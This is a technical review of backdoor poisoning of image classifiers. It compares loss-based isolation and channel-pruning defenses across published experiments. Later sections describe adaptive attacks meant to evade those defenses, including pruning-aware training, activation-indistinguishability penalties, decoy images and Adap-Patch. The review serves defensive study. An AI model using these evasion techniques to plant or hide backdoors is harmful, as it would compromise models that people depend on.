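| DBD | 18.19%, 90.96% | 17.09%, 85.46% | 0.09%, 0.45% |
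| D-ST | 10.48%, 7.28% | 45.48%, 99.98% | 91.52%, 100% |
| HARVEY | 83.04%, 100% | 55.69%, 100% | 99.52%, 99.99% |

On the WideResNet, D-ST found only 7% of the poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that the network was too small to learn the main task well enough during the split. The D-ST precision figures are puzzling, because precision on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 12.5% if everything outside the trusted 20% counts as suspect, as the paper's description implies.

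DBD's precision can't exceed 20% on these datasets, because it always sets aside half the images and only a tenth are poisoned. Its recall of 0.45% on Tiny ImageNet is more surprising. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to greater overlap between the losses of poisoned and clean images on this dataset, but even complete overlap would give a recall of about 50%. A recall near zero means that almost every poisoned image had a lower loss than the typical clean one, so DBD trusted it as clean. The final layers must have learned the trigger before the classes, probably because 200 classes are hard to learn in ten epochs.

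HARVEY found every poisoned image in CIFAR-10, but on ResNet18 it also discarded nearly 4,000 of the 45,000 clean ones. Average clean accuracy fell by only 0.46 points. But if the discarded images were mostly airplanes, as the third step of the method suggests, accuracy on airplanes could have fallen by 4.6 points with no change in the other nine classes. Accuracy by class would show whether this happened.

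### Patches compared with blended and warped images

The same defenses are much less reliable against other triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Zhao and Wressnegger measured these attack success rates:

| Defense | BadNets patch | Blended image | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0.37% | 6.59% | 55.81% |
| DBD | 14.65% | 99.91% | 15.27% |
| D-ST | 0.01% | 55.48% | 99.72% |
| CBD | 1.48% | 5.77% | 32.73% |
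| HARVEY | 0.56% | 0.58% | 1.22% |

The hardest trigger to stop varies with the setting. On Tiny ImageNet, ABL left the blended attack with a success rate of 99.99% but reduced the warping attack's to 1.68%, while on CIFAR-10 the warping attack was harder to stop. Against the BadNets patch, ABL kept the success rate below 5% in all five combinations of network and dataset that Zhao and Wressnegger tested.

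Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are harder to isolate and unlearn because they mix with the background and resemble patterns in clean images. Patches avoid this problem, but defenses can still fail against them. Zhao and Wressnegger write that all the defenses withstand patch attacks on ResNet18, but their table contradicts this for DBD, where an attack with an optimized 3-by-3 patch still had a 99.99% success rate.

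Results for the same defense can also differ widely between papers. Chen, Wu and Zhou measured success rates of 0.96% for the BadNets patch and 1.73% for blended images after DBD, also on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18. They used different triggers and poisoned 5% of the images instead of 10%, which would halve the number of stamped airplanes that DBD treats as clean. Neither comparison shows why the results differ.

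### Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues found that the precision of the isolated set hardly depends on γ, but they tested this only on the BadNets patch. Zhao and Wressnegger consider ABL sensitive to γ because networks learn different triggers at different speeds. If γ is too low, ABL may not separate poisoned images from clean ones, and if it is too high, the network learns too little of the main task. They therefore tried six values from 0 to 0.5 for each attack and reported the best result.

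A real defender can't choose the best value this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Pu and colleagues make the same objection and use one setting for all attacks. With γ = 0.8, ABL reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 92.00% to 71.98%. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 94.10% to 57.61% and the attack still succeeded 58.45% of the time.

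These figures may understate how well ABL works, because the threshold of 0.8 is above the 0.5 that its inventors recommend. Another possible cause is that the network has not learned the trigger yet when ABL isolates the images it suspects, as Pu and colleagues suggest. Imagenette has 9,469 training images, so a 5% poisoning rate amounts to about 470 stamped ones. If the trigger has not been learned, ABL would unlearn clean images, which damages the main task and leaves the trigger in place.

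The share of images to isolate is a similar choice. Chen, Wu and Zhou report that ABL found 94.76% of the images with the BadNets patch and wrongly flagged 0.68% of the clean ones. At their 5% poisoning rate, that is about 2,700 images, or 5.4% of the training set, so they can't have used ABL's default of 1%. Isolating about as many images as the attacker poisoned gives high recall, but a defender doesn't normally know that number.

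### Low poisoning rates, easy images and clean data

ABL also works when the attacker poisons only as many images as ABL isolates. At a 1% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch from 99.52% to 3.01%, with a clean accuracy of 88.13%. At lower rates, some of the isolated images must be clean. If only 250 images carry the patch, at least 250 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and ABL unlearns those too.

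The 500 images with the lowest loss may not include the patch images, because Shen and Sanghavi's network was initially slower to learn 250 stamped images than the clean ones. An attacker can take advantage of this by poisoning few images, since four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried at a 0.5% poisoning rate succeeded almost every time. They measured isolation precision only at a 10% poisoning rate, so the poisoning rate at which the search starts to fail is unknown.

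Easy clean images also have low loss, which makes poisoned images harder to pick out at any poisoning rate. An attacker can deliberately add easy clean images, for example by duplicating a single clean image many times. A natural shortcut, such as the hospital token in the X-ray example, could also make clean images easy to learn.

On a dataset without any poison, ABL still isolates 1% of the images and raises their loss. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.41%, compared with 89.12% for ordinary training, and it fell by 1.5 points on the German traffic signs and 1.6 points on the ImageNet subset. With HARVEY, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and by at most 1.3 points in the other tests. A defender who isn't sure whether the data are poisoned can therefore use either method with a modest drop in average accuracy. Chen, Wu and Zhou instead assume that the defender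 already knows the dataset contains poisoned images. Their method, PIPD, always divides the images into two groups, so the existence of a "poisoned" group is not evidence of an attack.

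## Removing the trigger by pruning channels

A defender who receives a finished network can't follow the loss of each training image, but can still switch off channels. Engineers were already pruning networks to reduce computation when Liu and colleagues turned pruning into a defense in 2018. Choosing which channels to prune is difficult. The trigger-activated change would identify those that respond to the patch, but a defender can't compute it without the trigger and has to use a substitute.

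### Removing the least active channels

The 2018 defense by Liu and colleagues uses low activity on clean images to choose which channels to prune. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of each channel. The defender then removes channels one at a time, from lowest average to highest, measuring clean accuracy after each removal and stopping when it has fallen by more than a chosen amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because removing channels there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

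"Fine-Pruning" describes three rough phases. At first neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate changes, because the removed channels respond to neither clean nor stamped images. Then the defender removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean images, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. In the last phase the defender starts removing channels that respond to clean images, and stops when clean accuracy falls.

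Liu and colleagues tested this on their face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger, on the speech-recognition network with the noise pattern, and on a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. In all three, the attack kept working until they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels, and then its success rate dropped sharply. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

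The traffic-sign figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the goal of that attack was only to cause a wrong answer. A note that covers part of a sign could cause some errors without any backdoor, so even a perfect repair might not bring the figure to zero.

### Why the attack survives so long

The defender removes channels in order of their activity on clean images, which does not measure how strongly they respond to the trigger. So although the attack survived until most of the layer's channels were gone, most of them may not have carried the trigger.

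A layer might have 100 channels, of which 65 are idle on every image, five respond only to the patch and 30 recognize objects. The idle and patch channels all have an average activation close to zero on clean images, so tiny differences decide the order in which they are pruned. If any one patch channel is enough to make the attack work, the attack fails only when the last of the five is pruned. When the patch channels come last among the 70, that takes pruning 70% of the layer, although only 5% of the channels carried the attack. Even when they are scattered at random among the 70, it takes pruning 59 channels on average.

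The collapse point in this example depends mostly on the number of idle channels. A layer in which 60 channels carried parts of the trigger could produce a similar curve, so the curve is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A better test is to remove channels by their trigger-activated change, as Xu and Koffas did.

The curves show that in these three networks, clean accuracy was still close to its original level when the attack collapsed, so the main task could do without the channels removed up to that point. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, a defender without the trigger can't tell when this happens and can only use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

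### Fine-tuning after pruning

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little longer, usually with a small step size. A defender can do this on clean images, and might hope that the network then forgets the trigger. Liu and colleagues argue that this often fails because trigger channels are silent on clean images. If a channel's output is

a = ReLU(w · x + b),

and w · x + b is negative on every clean image, then a is zero and small changes to w or b leave it at zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to w and b is therefore zero as well. The weights that carry a to the next layer have a gradient proportional to a, which is also zero. Fine-tuning leaves all these weights alone, and a stamped image still activates the channel.

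Fine-pruning first removes the silent channels, then fine-tunes the network to restore the clean accuracy lost in pruning. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100%, 97.8% | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0%, 99.0% | 43.5%, 99.0% | 2.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1%, 84.9% | 92.1%, 85.7% | 28.8%, 87.3% |

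The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation, but the face result doesn't. The channels that responded to the sunglasses were supposed to be dormant on clean faces, yet fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Perhaps some of them were slightly active on clean faces. Also, although zero gradients leave a silent channel's own weights unchanged, fine-tuning changes the layers before and after it, which can alter the input the channel receives or how much other channels influence the decision.

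Fine-pruning is much faster than training a new network. The networks converged within minutes of fine-tuning on fast graphics processors, while training a network such as AlexNet from scratch could take days at the time.

### The failure on CIFAR-10 in 2021

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared their isolation method with earlier defenses and found that the BadNets patch still had an attack success rate of 99.98% on CIFAR-10 after fine-pruning, even though the trigger was simple and fine-pruning was designed for this kind of attack. Three differences from the 2018 experiments could explain the failure.

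The success of pruning depends first on whether the trigger channels were dormant on clean images. Suppose one channel averages 0.4 on clean images and rises to 6 when the patch is present, while another stays at 0.1 with or without it. The pruning rule removes the second channel first, because it ranks channels only by their activation on clean images. Li and colleagues used a WideResNet-16-1, whose last convolutional layer has only 64 channels, compared with 256 in the traffic-sign detector. A narrow layer probably has fewer idle channels, so the network is more likely to detect the patch with channels that also respond to clean images.

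Pruning also stops sooner in a narrow network. If every channel contributes to the main task, accuracy drops after a few removals, and the defender stops before reaching the channels that matter to the attack. The fine-tuning that follows may not remove the trigger either. Liu and colleagues expect it to remove a trigger from channels that are active on clean images, because it updates those channels' weights. But no clean image carries the patch, so responding to it less doesn't lower the loss, and the updates could leave the response intact.

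A trigger can also survive pruning because of the network's architecture. In a residual network such as WideResNet, each block adds its result to its own input, so information can bypass the block's convolutional layers. If a stamped image gets 6 points for "airplane" through this bypass and 4 through the last convolutional layer, removing every channel of that layer still leaves 6 points, which may be enough to produce that label. AlexNet, which Liu and colleagues used for speech, has no such bypass.

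A full pruning curve would help separate these explanations. If the attack survived the removal of all 64 channels, the bypass would be the likely cause. If it collapsed only after clean accuracy had dropped, the trigger and the main task probably shared channels.

Later experiments suggest that the amount of pruning matters too. Iwahana and colleagues removed 20% of the channels from a ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs, but the patch attack still succeeded on 100% of stamped images. Removing 20% would not have stopped the attack in the 2018 networks either. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the share of pruned channels to get the best performance and reduced the success rate to 2.97%. But fine-tuning alone reduced it to 2.16% in the same test, so pruning may have contributed nothing.

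### Other ways to choose channels

Later methods look for signs other than idleness that a channel is suspicious. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, from 2021, looks for channels that can do a lot of damage when disturbed slightly. It changes the weights and biases of all channels, within a fixed bound, in the direction that most raises the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, this can activate the trigger channels even though no image carries the patch. The method then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each channel, which scales the channel's weights, so that the loss stays low both with and without the disturbance. It removes the channels whose mask values end up below a threshold. The method needs clean images, typically 500, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

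Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, from 2023, also needs only a small clean set. It first raises the loss on clean images until the network can no longer classify them well. It then learns a mask over the channels that restores as much clean accuracy as possible. Channels that recognize frogs and trucks help this recovery, but a channel that detects only the patch does not, so its mask value stays low and the method removes it. The method could fail if a channel detects both the patch and ordinary objects, because the recovery would keep it.

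Pre-activation entropy pruning, from 2022, uses the suspect training data instead of clean images. A channel's values before ReLU tend to form one broad peak, but if the channel responds to the patch, the stamped images form a second peak. The method scales all channels to the same variance and computes the entropy of each distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. A bell curve has the highest possible entropy for a given variance, so low entropy suggests two separate peaks. The method removes channels whose entropy is unusually low.

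An invented example shows that this works better when many images carry the patch. Suppose a channel's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean images and on 10 for stamped ones. After scaling, the entropy is about 0.59 at a 10% poisoning rate and 1.13 at 1%, compared with 1.42 for a single bell curve. Clean images alone would produce no second peak, so a defender who receives a network without its training data can't use the method. Neither of the 2025 comparisons discussed below includes it.

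### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

Zheng and colleagues need no images at all. Their method, Channel Lipschitz Pruning, starts from the idea that a channel must be very sensitive to its input if a nine-pixel patch can change it a lot. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for all inputs x and x′. If L is 5, no change to the input can produce a change in the output more than five times as large.

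This constant is hard to compute exactly for a channel deep inside a network, but it has a simple upper bound. Each layer can lengthen a change by at most a factor called the spectral norm of its weights, and ReLU never lengthens it. For instance, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1 has a spectral norm of 3. The bound for a channel is the product of the factors of all earlier layers and the factor of the channel's own weights. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so a defender can compare them using only the last one. Zheng and colleagues approximate it by rearranging the channel's weights into a matrix and computing that matrix's spectral norm. They also account for batch normalization, which rescales each channel after the convolution.

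If σ_k is this score for channel k, the method removes the channel when

σ_k > mean + u × standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are over all channels in the same layer. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The computation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 22 seconds on a graphics processor for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

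The method cut the success rate of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 to 1.38% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell from 99.89% to 0.61%, and clean accuracy from 62.99% to 62.94%. The method also worked when the attacker labeled each stamped image as the class after its true one, instead of using a single target class. It reduced that attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.89% to 1.06%, compared with 66.82% for fine-pruning and 86.22% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

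The poisoning rate made little difference to the results of pruning. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the attack success rate after pruning was between 1.38% and 6.42%. The paper's rows for 1% and 10% seem to be swapped, because the 1% row matches the main experiment, which used 10%, but this doesn't affect the range.

A high score means that some input could change the channel a lot, but the method doesn't check whether that input is a patch. A channel with large weights may instead detect an edge that helps the network recognize trucks. Zheng and colleagues use the score in place of the trigger-activated change because they observed that the two were correlated. This correlation comes from training and may not hold for every network. The best value of u also depends on the architecture. They generally recommend values between 3 and 4, but about 9 worked best for VGG-16.

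### When an outlier stops being one

A rule that looks for outliers also depends on how many channels stand out. Take a layer with 64 channels. One has a score of 5 and the other 63 have a score of 1. The mean is 68/64 = 1.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.496, so the threshold at u = 3 is

1.0625 + 3 × 0.496 = 2.55.

The channel with a score of 5 is far above it, and the method removes it.

If 16 channels share the same excess of 4, each has a score of 1.25, while the other 48 stay at 1. The mean is unchanged, but the standard deviation falls to 0.108 and the threshold to 1.39. All 16 channels are below the threshold, so the method removes nothing, although together they could contribute as much to the attack as the single channel did.

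Making these 16 channels more conspicuous doesn't help either. If each had a score of 5, the mean would rise to 2, the standard deviation to 1.73 and the threshold to 7.2. In general, when k of n channels share one high score and the rest share a lower one, the high score lies

√((n − k)/k)

standard deviations above the mean, whatever the size of the gap. This exceeds 3 only if k is less than a tenth of n. In a layer with 64 channels, the method would find up to six such channels but none if there were seven. In a layer with 512 channels, the limit is 51.

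A larger u makes the limit stricter. At u = 5, fewer than one channel in 26 can be an outlier. At u = 9, the value that suited VGG-16, a layer with 64 channels can't have any outliers, because no channel can be more than √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations above the mean. The successful results for VGG-16 must therefore come from its wider layers.

Real scores vary more smoothly than in these examples, and the score measures a channel's sensitivity, not its contribution to the attack. But the calculation shows why this defense depends heavily on the response being concentrated in a few channels. An attacker who knows the rule can try to spread the response over more channels, as Xu and Koffas's attack Grond does.

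### Re-tests from 2025

Two comparisons from 2025 tested several pruning defenses against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting of Zheng and colleagues' best-known result. Xu and Koffas used a 3-by-3 patch and poisoned 5% of the images, while Iwahana and colleagues used a sunflower picture as the patch and poisoned 10%. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

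| Defense | Zheng and colleagues | Xu and Koffas | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 93.86% | 100%, 93.13% | 100%, 93.81% |
| Fine-pruning | 2.97%, 92.18% | 71.71%, 92.42% | 100%, 93.68% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | unclear | 1.06%, 91.60% | 2.67%, 87.89% |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 1.38%, 93.46% | 49.02%, 88.99% | 33.10%, 91.30% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | not tested | 13.82%, 84.04% | 6.90%, 93.17% |

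The entry is "unclear" because the 2022 paper probably contains a copying error. It reports 5.40% and 91.67% for both Adversarial Neuron Pruning and another defense, and the same duplication appears for two other attacks.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning did much worse in both re-tests than in the original paper. The poisoning rate is an unlikely cause, since Zheng and colleagues got 6.42% at the 5% rate that Xu and Koffas used. Zheng and colleagues trained for 150 epochs with an initial step size of 0.1, while Xu and Koffas trained for 200 epochs with a step size of 0.01. These settings can affect how large each channel's weights become, and the defense depends entirely on those weights. Nobody seems to have varied the settings one at a time.

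Adversarial Neuron Pruning was the most reliable of the four in this setting, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning lowered it by 0.6 to 9.1 points. Fine-pruning preserved clean accuracy best in the re-tests, mostly because it left the backdoor in place. In the study by Xu and Koffas, fine-pruning with 5% of the training data as clean images did worse against the patch than fine-tuning alone with 1%, which reduced the attack success rate to 43.96%.

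Iwahana and colleagues also tested the defenses on two other datasets and on ResNet-50, a deeper network. Each of the four pruning methods either failed to stop the patch or ruined the network in at least one of these settings.

| Defense | German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 95.08% | 99.97%, 61.98% | 100%, 91.48% |
| Fine-pruning | 100%, 95.31% | 99.94%, 58.26% | 58.88%, 91.02% |
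| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 100%, 89.53% | 91.76%, 43.78% | 4.40%, 15.44% |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 92.98%, 93.74% | 0.25%, 35.09% | 9.33%, 63.83% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 2.96%, 80.69% | 0.09%, 61.19% | 100%, 91.10% |

Some of these results reflect the choice of threshold more than the method. On Tiny ImageNet, Channel Lipschitz Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 27 points in Iwahana and colleagues' tests but by almost nothing in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Iwahana and colleagues kept the threshold u at 3, while Zheng and colleagues had raised it to 5 for this dataset, which removes fewer channels. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the 2025 study changed the threshold from 0.4 on the traffic signs to 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, but still got poor results on both. On ResNet-50, the same method left a network with 15.44% clean accuracy, so its low attack success rate is little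 evidence that the method works.

The re-tests' results also differ from each other. On the German traffic sign dataset, Xu and Koffas found that Channel Lipschitz Pruning reduced the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 0.47%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.19% to 96.38%. Iwahana and colleagues used the same dataset and the same type of network, but measured a success rate of 92.98% after pruning. The two studies used different patches, which may explain part of the gap. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a newer network, InceptionNeXt, Xu and Koffas found that the method reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.03% to 64.86% and lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 points.

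Xu and Koffas could prune the backdoor away when they used the trigger to choose the channels, so its survival in several re-tests of pruning methods doesn't mean that the patch is inseparable from the main task. These methods often pick the wrong channels or stop at the wrong point.

Xu and Koffas suspect that fine-tuning outperformed pruning in their comparison because it can adjust every channel, while pruning changes only a few. FT-SAM, the retraining method that shrinks unusually large weights, cut the BadNets patch's success rate to below 3% on all three of their datasets. But fine-tuning can also be unreliable. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, FT-SAM did equally well on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but the patch still succeeded 26.27% of the time with ResNet-50 and 100% of the time on the traffic signs.

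### Reconstructing the trigger-activated change

In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed a defense that estimates the trigger-activated change without the trigger. They compute a last-layer shift for each class using 5% of the training data, or 2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10. They then use the suspected target class's shift as an estimate of the real trigger's effect.

They then fine-tune the network to ignore this shift. For each clean image with label y, training minimizes

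ℓ(h, y) + β × ℓ(h + s, y),

where h is the image's activations in the last layer, s is the shift and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss after the final layer. The first term preserves the main task. The second requires the network to classify a frog as a frog even when its activations move towards "airplane" as they would if the frog carried a patch. This gives fine-tuning the pressure against the trigger that ordinary clean images lack.

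Against the BadNets patch, the results were more consistent than those of the pruning methods:

| Setting | Attack success rate before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100%, 10.88% | 93.81%, 92.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 100%, 4.68% | 91.48%, 88.97% |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 100%, 6.78% | 95.08%, 94.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.97%, 0.00% | 61.98%, 56.33% |

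The drop was 5.7 points on Tiny ImageNet and between 0.8 and 2.5 points elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the patch was the hardest to remove of the six triggers studied. One possible reason is that the method computes the shift once, before fine-tuning. As the network changes, the shift that the real patch causes can change too, and the estimate may no longer match it.

Iwahana and colleagues also used the estimated shift for pruning, removing the 20% of channels that it ranked highest. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell to 37.74% and clean accuracy to 88.87%. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images raised clean accuracy to 93.66%, but it also returned the attack success rate to 100%, the opposite of what fine-pruning is supposed to do. The remaining channels probably still carried a weaker response to the patch, and fine-tuning may have strengthened that response while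 restoring accuracy on clean images.

Successful pruning doesn't seem to require a good estimate of the trigger-activated change either. On Tiny ImageNet, the last-layer channels that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning selected overlapped little with those that had the highest trigger-activated change. The method still reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0.09% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. It may have blocked the patch's effect in an earlier layer, which comparing last-layer channels would miss.

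The method can also work without identifying the target class. In another test, the researchers instead used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step. On CIFAR-10, the patch's success rate fell to 16.13%, compared with 10.88% when the target class was identified, and clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell to 0.25%, but clean accuracy dropped by 8.8 points instead of 5.7.

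The identification step also needs a threshold. The researchers standardize the length of each class's shift by subtracting the mean over all classes and dividing by the standard deviation. They flag a class below −2.0 on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, or below −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. With the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the target class was at −2.35 and the next lowest at −0.44. The CIFAR-10 threshold would have raised a false alarm on a clean Tiny ImageNet network, whose lowest class was at −2.45. The Tiny ImageNet threshold could never flag a class on CIFAR-10, because one class among ten can be at most three standard deviations from the mean. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the attacker chose a single target class, and they leave attacks with several targets to future work.

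## Attacks that slow trigger learning or spread it across more channels

Loss-based isolation works when a network learns the patch early, and pruning works when a few channels carry most of the response. An attacker who knows this can design an adaptive attack, which targets a particular defense. Its success depends largely on whether the attacker can only alter training images or also controls the training.

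### Keeping the loss high

When Li and colleagues proposed ABL in 2021, they noted that an adaptive attack might keep the loss on poisoned images above ABL's threshold. They wrote that nobody yet knew how to design such an attack without manipulating the training, and left the question to future work.

An attacker who can only alter data can slow learning simply by poisoning fewer images. Shen and Sanghavi's network learned 250 stamped images later than the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time. This doesn't show that 250 stamped images would escape ABL, because Shen and Sanghavi used ordinary training, whereas ABL holds the loss of clean images near its threshold during the search.

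The three slower attacks that Li and colleagues tested did not escape it. Two of them, FC and LBA, are feature-space attacks, which target the activations inside a network instead of adding a simple pattern to the pixels. The third is SIG, the wave pattern. The table compares these three with the six fast attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Of all these attacks, only BadNets uses a plain stamped patch.

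| Attack | Loss on poisoned images near zero after two epochs | Attack success rate without defense | Attack success rate after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | yes | 100% | 3.04% |
| Trojan | yes | 100% | 3.81% |
| Blended images | yes | 100% | 16.23% |
| Input-specific patterns | yes | 100% | 18.46% |
| Clean-label | yes | 99.83% | 0% |
| DFST (image style) | yes | 99.76% | 5.33% |
| SIG | no | 99.46% | 0.09% |
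| LBA | no | 99.13% | 0.06% |
| FC | no | 88.52% | 0.08% |

ABL reduced the success rates of all three slow attacks to below 0.1%, a better result than against five of the six fast ones. One reason may be that ABL doesn't isolate any images until epoch 20. The loss curves differ most in the first few epochs, but by epoch 20 the network has had time to learn the slower triggers too. A trigger would have to stay hard to learn for much longer than these did to evade ABL.

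The slow attacks may also be easy to remove for reasons unrelated to speed. Three of the four attacks that ABL reduced to below 0.1% (SIG, FC and the clean-label attack) leave the poisoned images correctly labeled.

### Does a slow trigger have to be weak?

If Li and colleagues are right that a trigger must be easy to learn, an attacker can evade isolation only by weakening the attack.

The paper's own results don't fit this claim well. LBA was slow but still reached a 99.13% success rate. FC had the lowest success rate, but it was the only attack with a single source class, so its rate measures something different from the others.

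The results at a 1% poisoning rate partly support the claim. SIG's success rate fell to 62.13%, while the BadNets patch, the Trojan trigger, blended images and input-specific patterns all stayed above 97%, so SIG, the slow trigger, did need more poisoned images than these four. But the clean-label attack, which the network had learned quickly at 10%, fell further, to 54.39%. How quickly a network learns a trigger at a high poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to how many poisoned images the attack needs.

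The claim also conflates how fast a network learns a trigger with how reliably it responds to the trigger after training. In the small network that Li and Liu analyzed, halving the trigger's size makes learning take eight times as long. If the full-size trigger took two epochs, the smaller one would take 16. After 100 epochs, the network could respond to both equally reliably, so a slowly learned trigger doesn't necessarily make the attack weak.

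The network still has to learn a slow trigger before training ends, or the attack fails. This is a much weaker requirement than learning it before the main task. The attack can also fail if the network memorizes the poisoned pictures one by one, because their loss is then too low to drive much learning of the patch.

A defender can respond to a slower trigger by waiting longer before isolating suspect images. Li and colleagues tried isolating images after 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs. The success rate of the BadNets patch after ABL rose only from 1.12% to 4.05%, and clean accuracy stayed between 84.28% and 86.11%. However, they tested only four of the fast attacks, so the results show that waiting does little harm to the defense against those attacks, but not that it catches slow triggers.

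### Decoy images

Zhao and Wressnegger tested a different way to mislead a defense that looks for images that are easy to learn. Their attacker copies one harmless image many times and leaves the trigger unchanged. The copies are as easy to learn as the stamped images, so the defense might isolate them instead. The attacker needs to control only the training data.

Even with the decoy, HARVEY reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch attack on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 to 0.78% when the copied image belonged to the target class and to 0.28% when it didn't. The highest success rate among all six triggers was 2.57%, for image warping.

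HARVEY probably withstands the decoy because, in its final split, it marks every image above a certain predicted probability as suspect, however many there are. The copies therefore join the stamped images without displacing them. ABL isolates a fixed 1% of the images, so enough copies could in principle fill that quota. Zhao and Wressnegger report the test only for their own defense.

The decoy did make HARVEY discard more clean images. The reported scores imply that, with the usual 5,000 stamped images, it discarded about 6,100 clean ones when the copied image was in the target class, compared with nearly 4,000 without the decoy. Clean accuracy was 92.34%, one point lower than without the decoy. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the drop to the copies, which replace varied training images with repetitions of one picture. They do not report the accuracy of an undefended network trained on the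 same data, which would have shown how much the repetitions alone lowered accuracy.

This test also leaves the 2021 question open, because the decoy gives the defender more easy images to deal with but doesn't make the trigger harder to learn.

### Putting the trigger on channels that the main task needs

In 2018, Liu and colleagues introduced the pruning defense together with the first adaptive attack on it. Their "pruning-aware" attack makes clean and stamped images activate the same channels. Removing the channels that are dormant on clean images therefore doesn't remove the backdoor, because the channels that carry it are also active on clean images. The attacker must control the training.

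Liu and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the network after pruning it, a combination they call fine-pruning. An attacker can avoid pruning by moving the trigger onto active channels, but the trigger then loses the protection from fine-tuning that it had in dormant channels. They report that fine-pruning disabled the backdoor in every attack they tried, in some cases reducing the attack's success rate to 0% while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4%.

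Fine-tuning may not always remove such a trigger, and the later failures of fine-pruning against ordinary patches on CIFAR-10 suggest that the response can survive. The 2018 results also come from only three systems, one of them for speech.

### Making stamped and clean images look alike inside the network

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) challenges the broader assumption that stamped and clean images produce visibly different activations. The attacker controls the training and penalizes the network for such differences while it learns the trigger. The trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels stamped in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images.

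The experiments compared this attack with ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10, using VGG, an older convolutional design. Two of the three defenses filter the training data based on activations and then retrain the network. The third prunes the channels whose average activation changes most when a reconstructed trigger is present.

| Defense | Ordinary patch attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | success rate 1.5% | success rate 97.3% |
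| Activation clustering | success rate 1.9% | success rate 96.2% |
| Pruning by activation difference | backdoor removed with almost no loss of accuracy | backdoor removed, but accuracy falls to 20% |

An accuracy of 20% is close to the 10% expected from random guessing, so the pruned network is useless. The patch and the main task had become so entangled in that layer that pruning couldn't remove one without the other. Tan and Shokri also describe a narrower attack on this type of pruning. It reduces the activations of the channels that the defense would select, and so exploits the difference between the size of a channel's response and its influence on the output.

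The two filtering results depend on an unusual setup in which the defender has the poisoned training data but computes the activations with the attacker's network. A defender with the data could instead train a new network and filter with that. The new network would be trained without the attacker's penalty, so the patch should leave its usual traces. The results should be roughly those for the ordinary attack, 1.5% and 1.9%, because the stamped images are the same. A customer who receives only the finished network doesn't have this option.

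Adap-Patch, an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, aims for a similar effect by changing only the training data. It weakens the link between the patch and the target label in the training set, so that stamped images mix more with clean ones in the last layers. It also uses a stronger trigger at test time than during training, which is another reason an attack can be strong even when the network learns the trigger slowly. Xu, Koffas and colleagues point out that the patch remains visible, so a person who looks at the images may still notice it.

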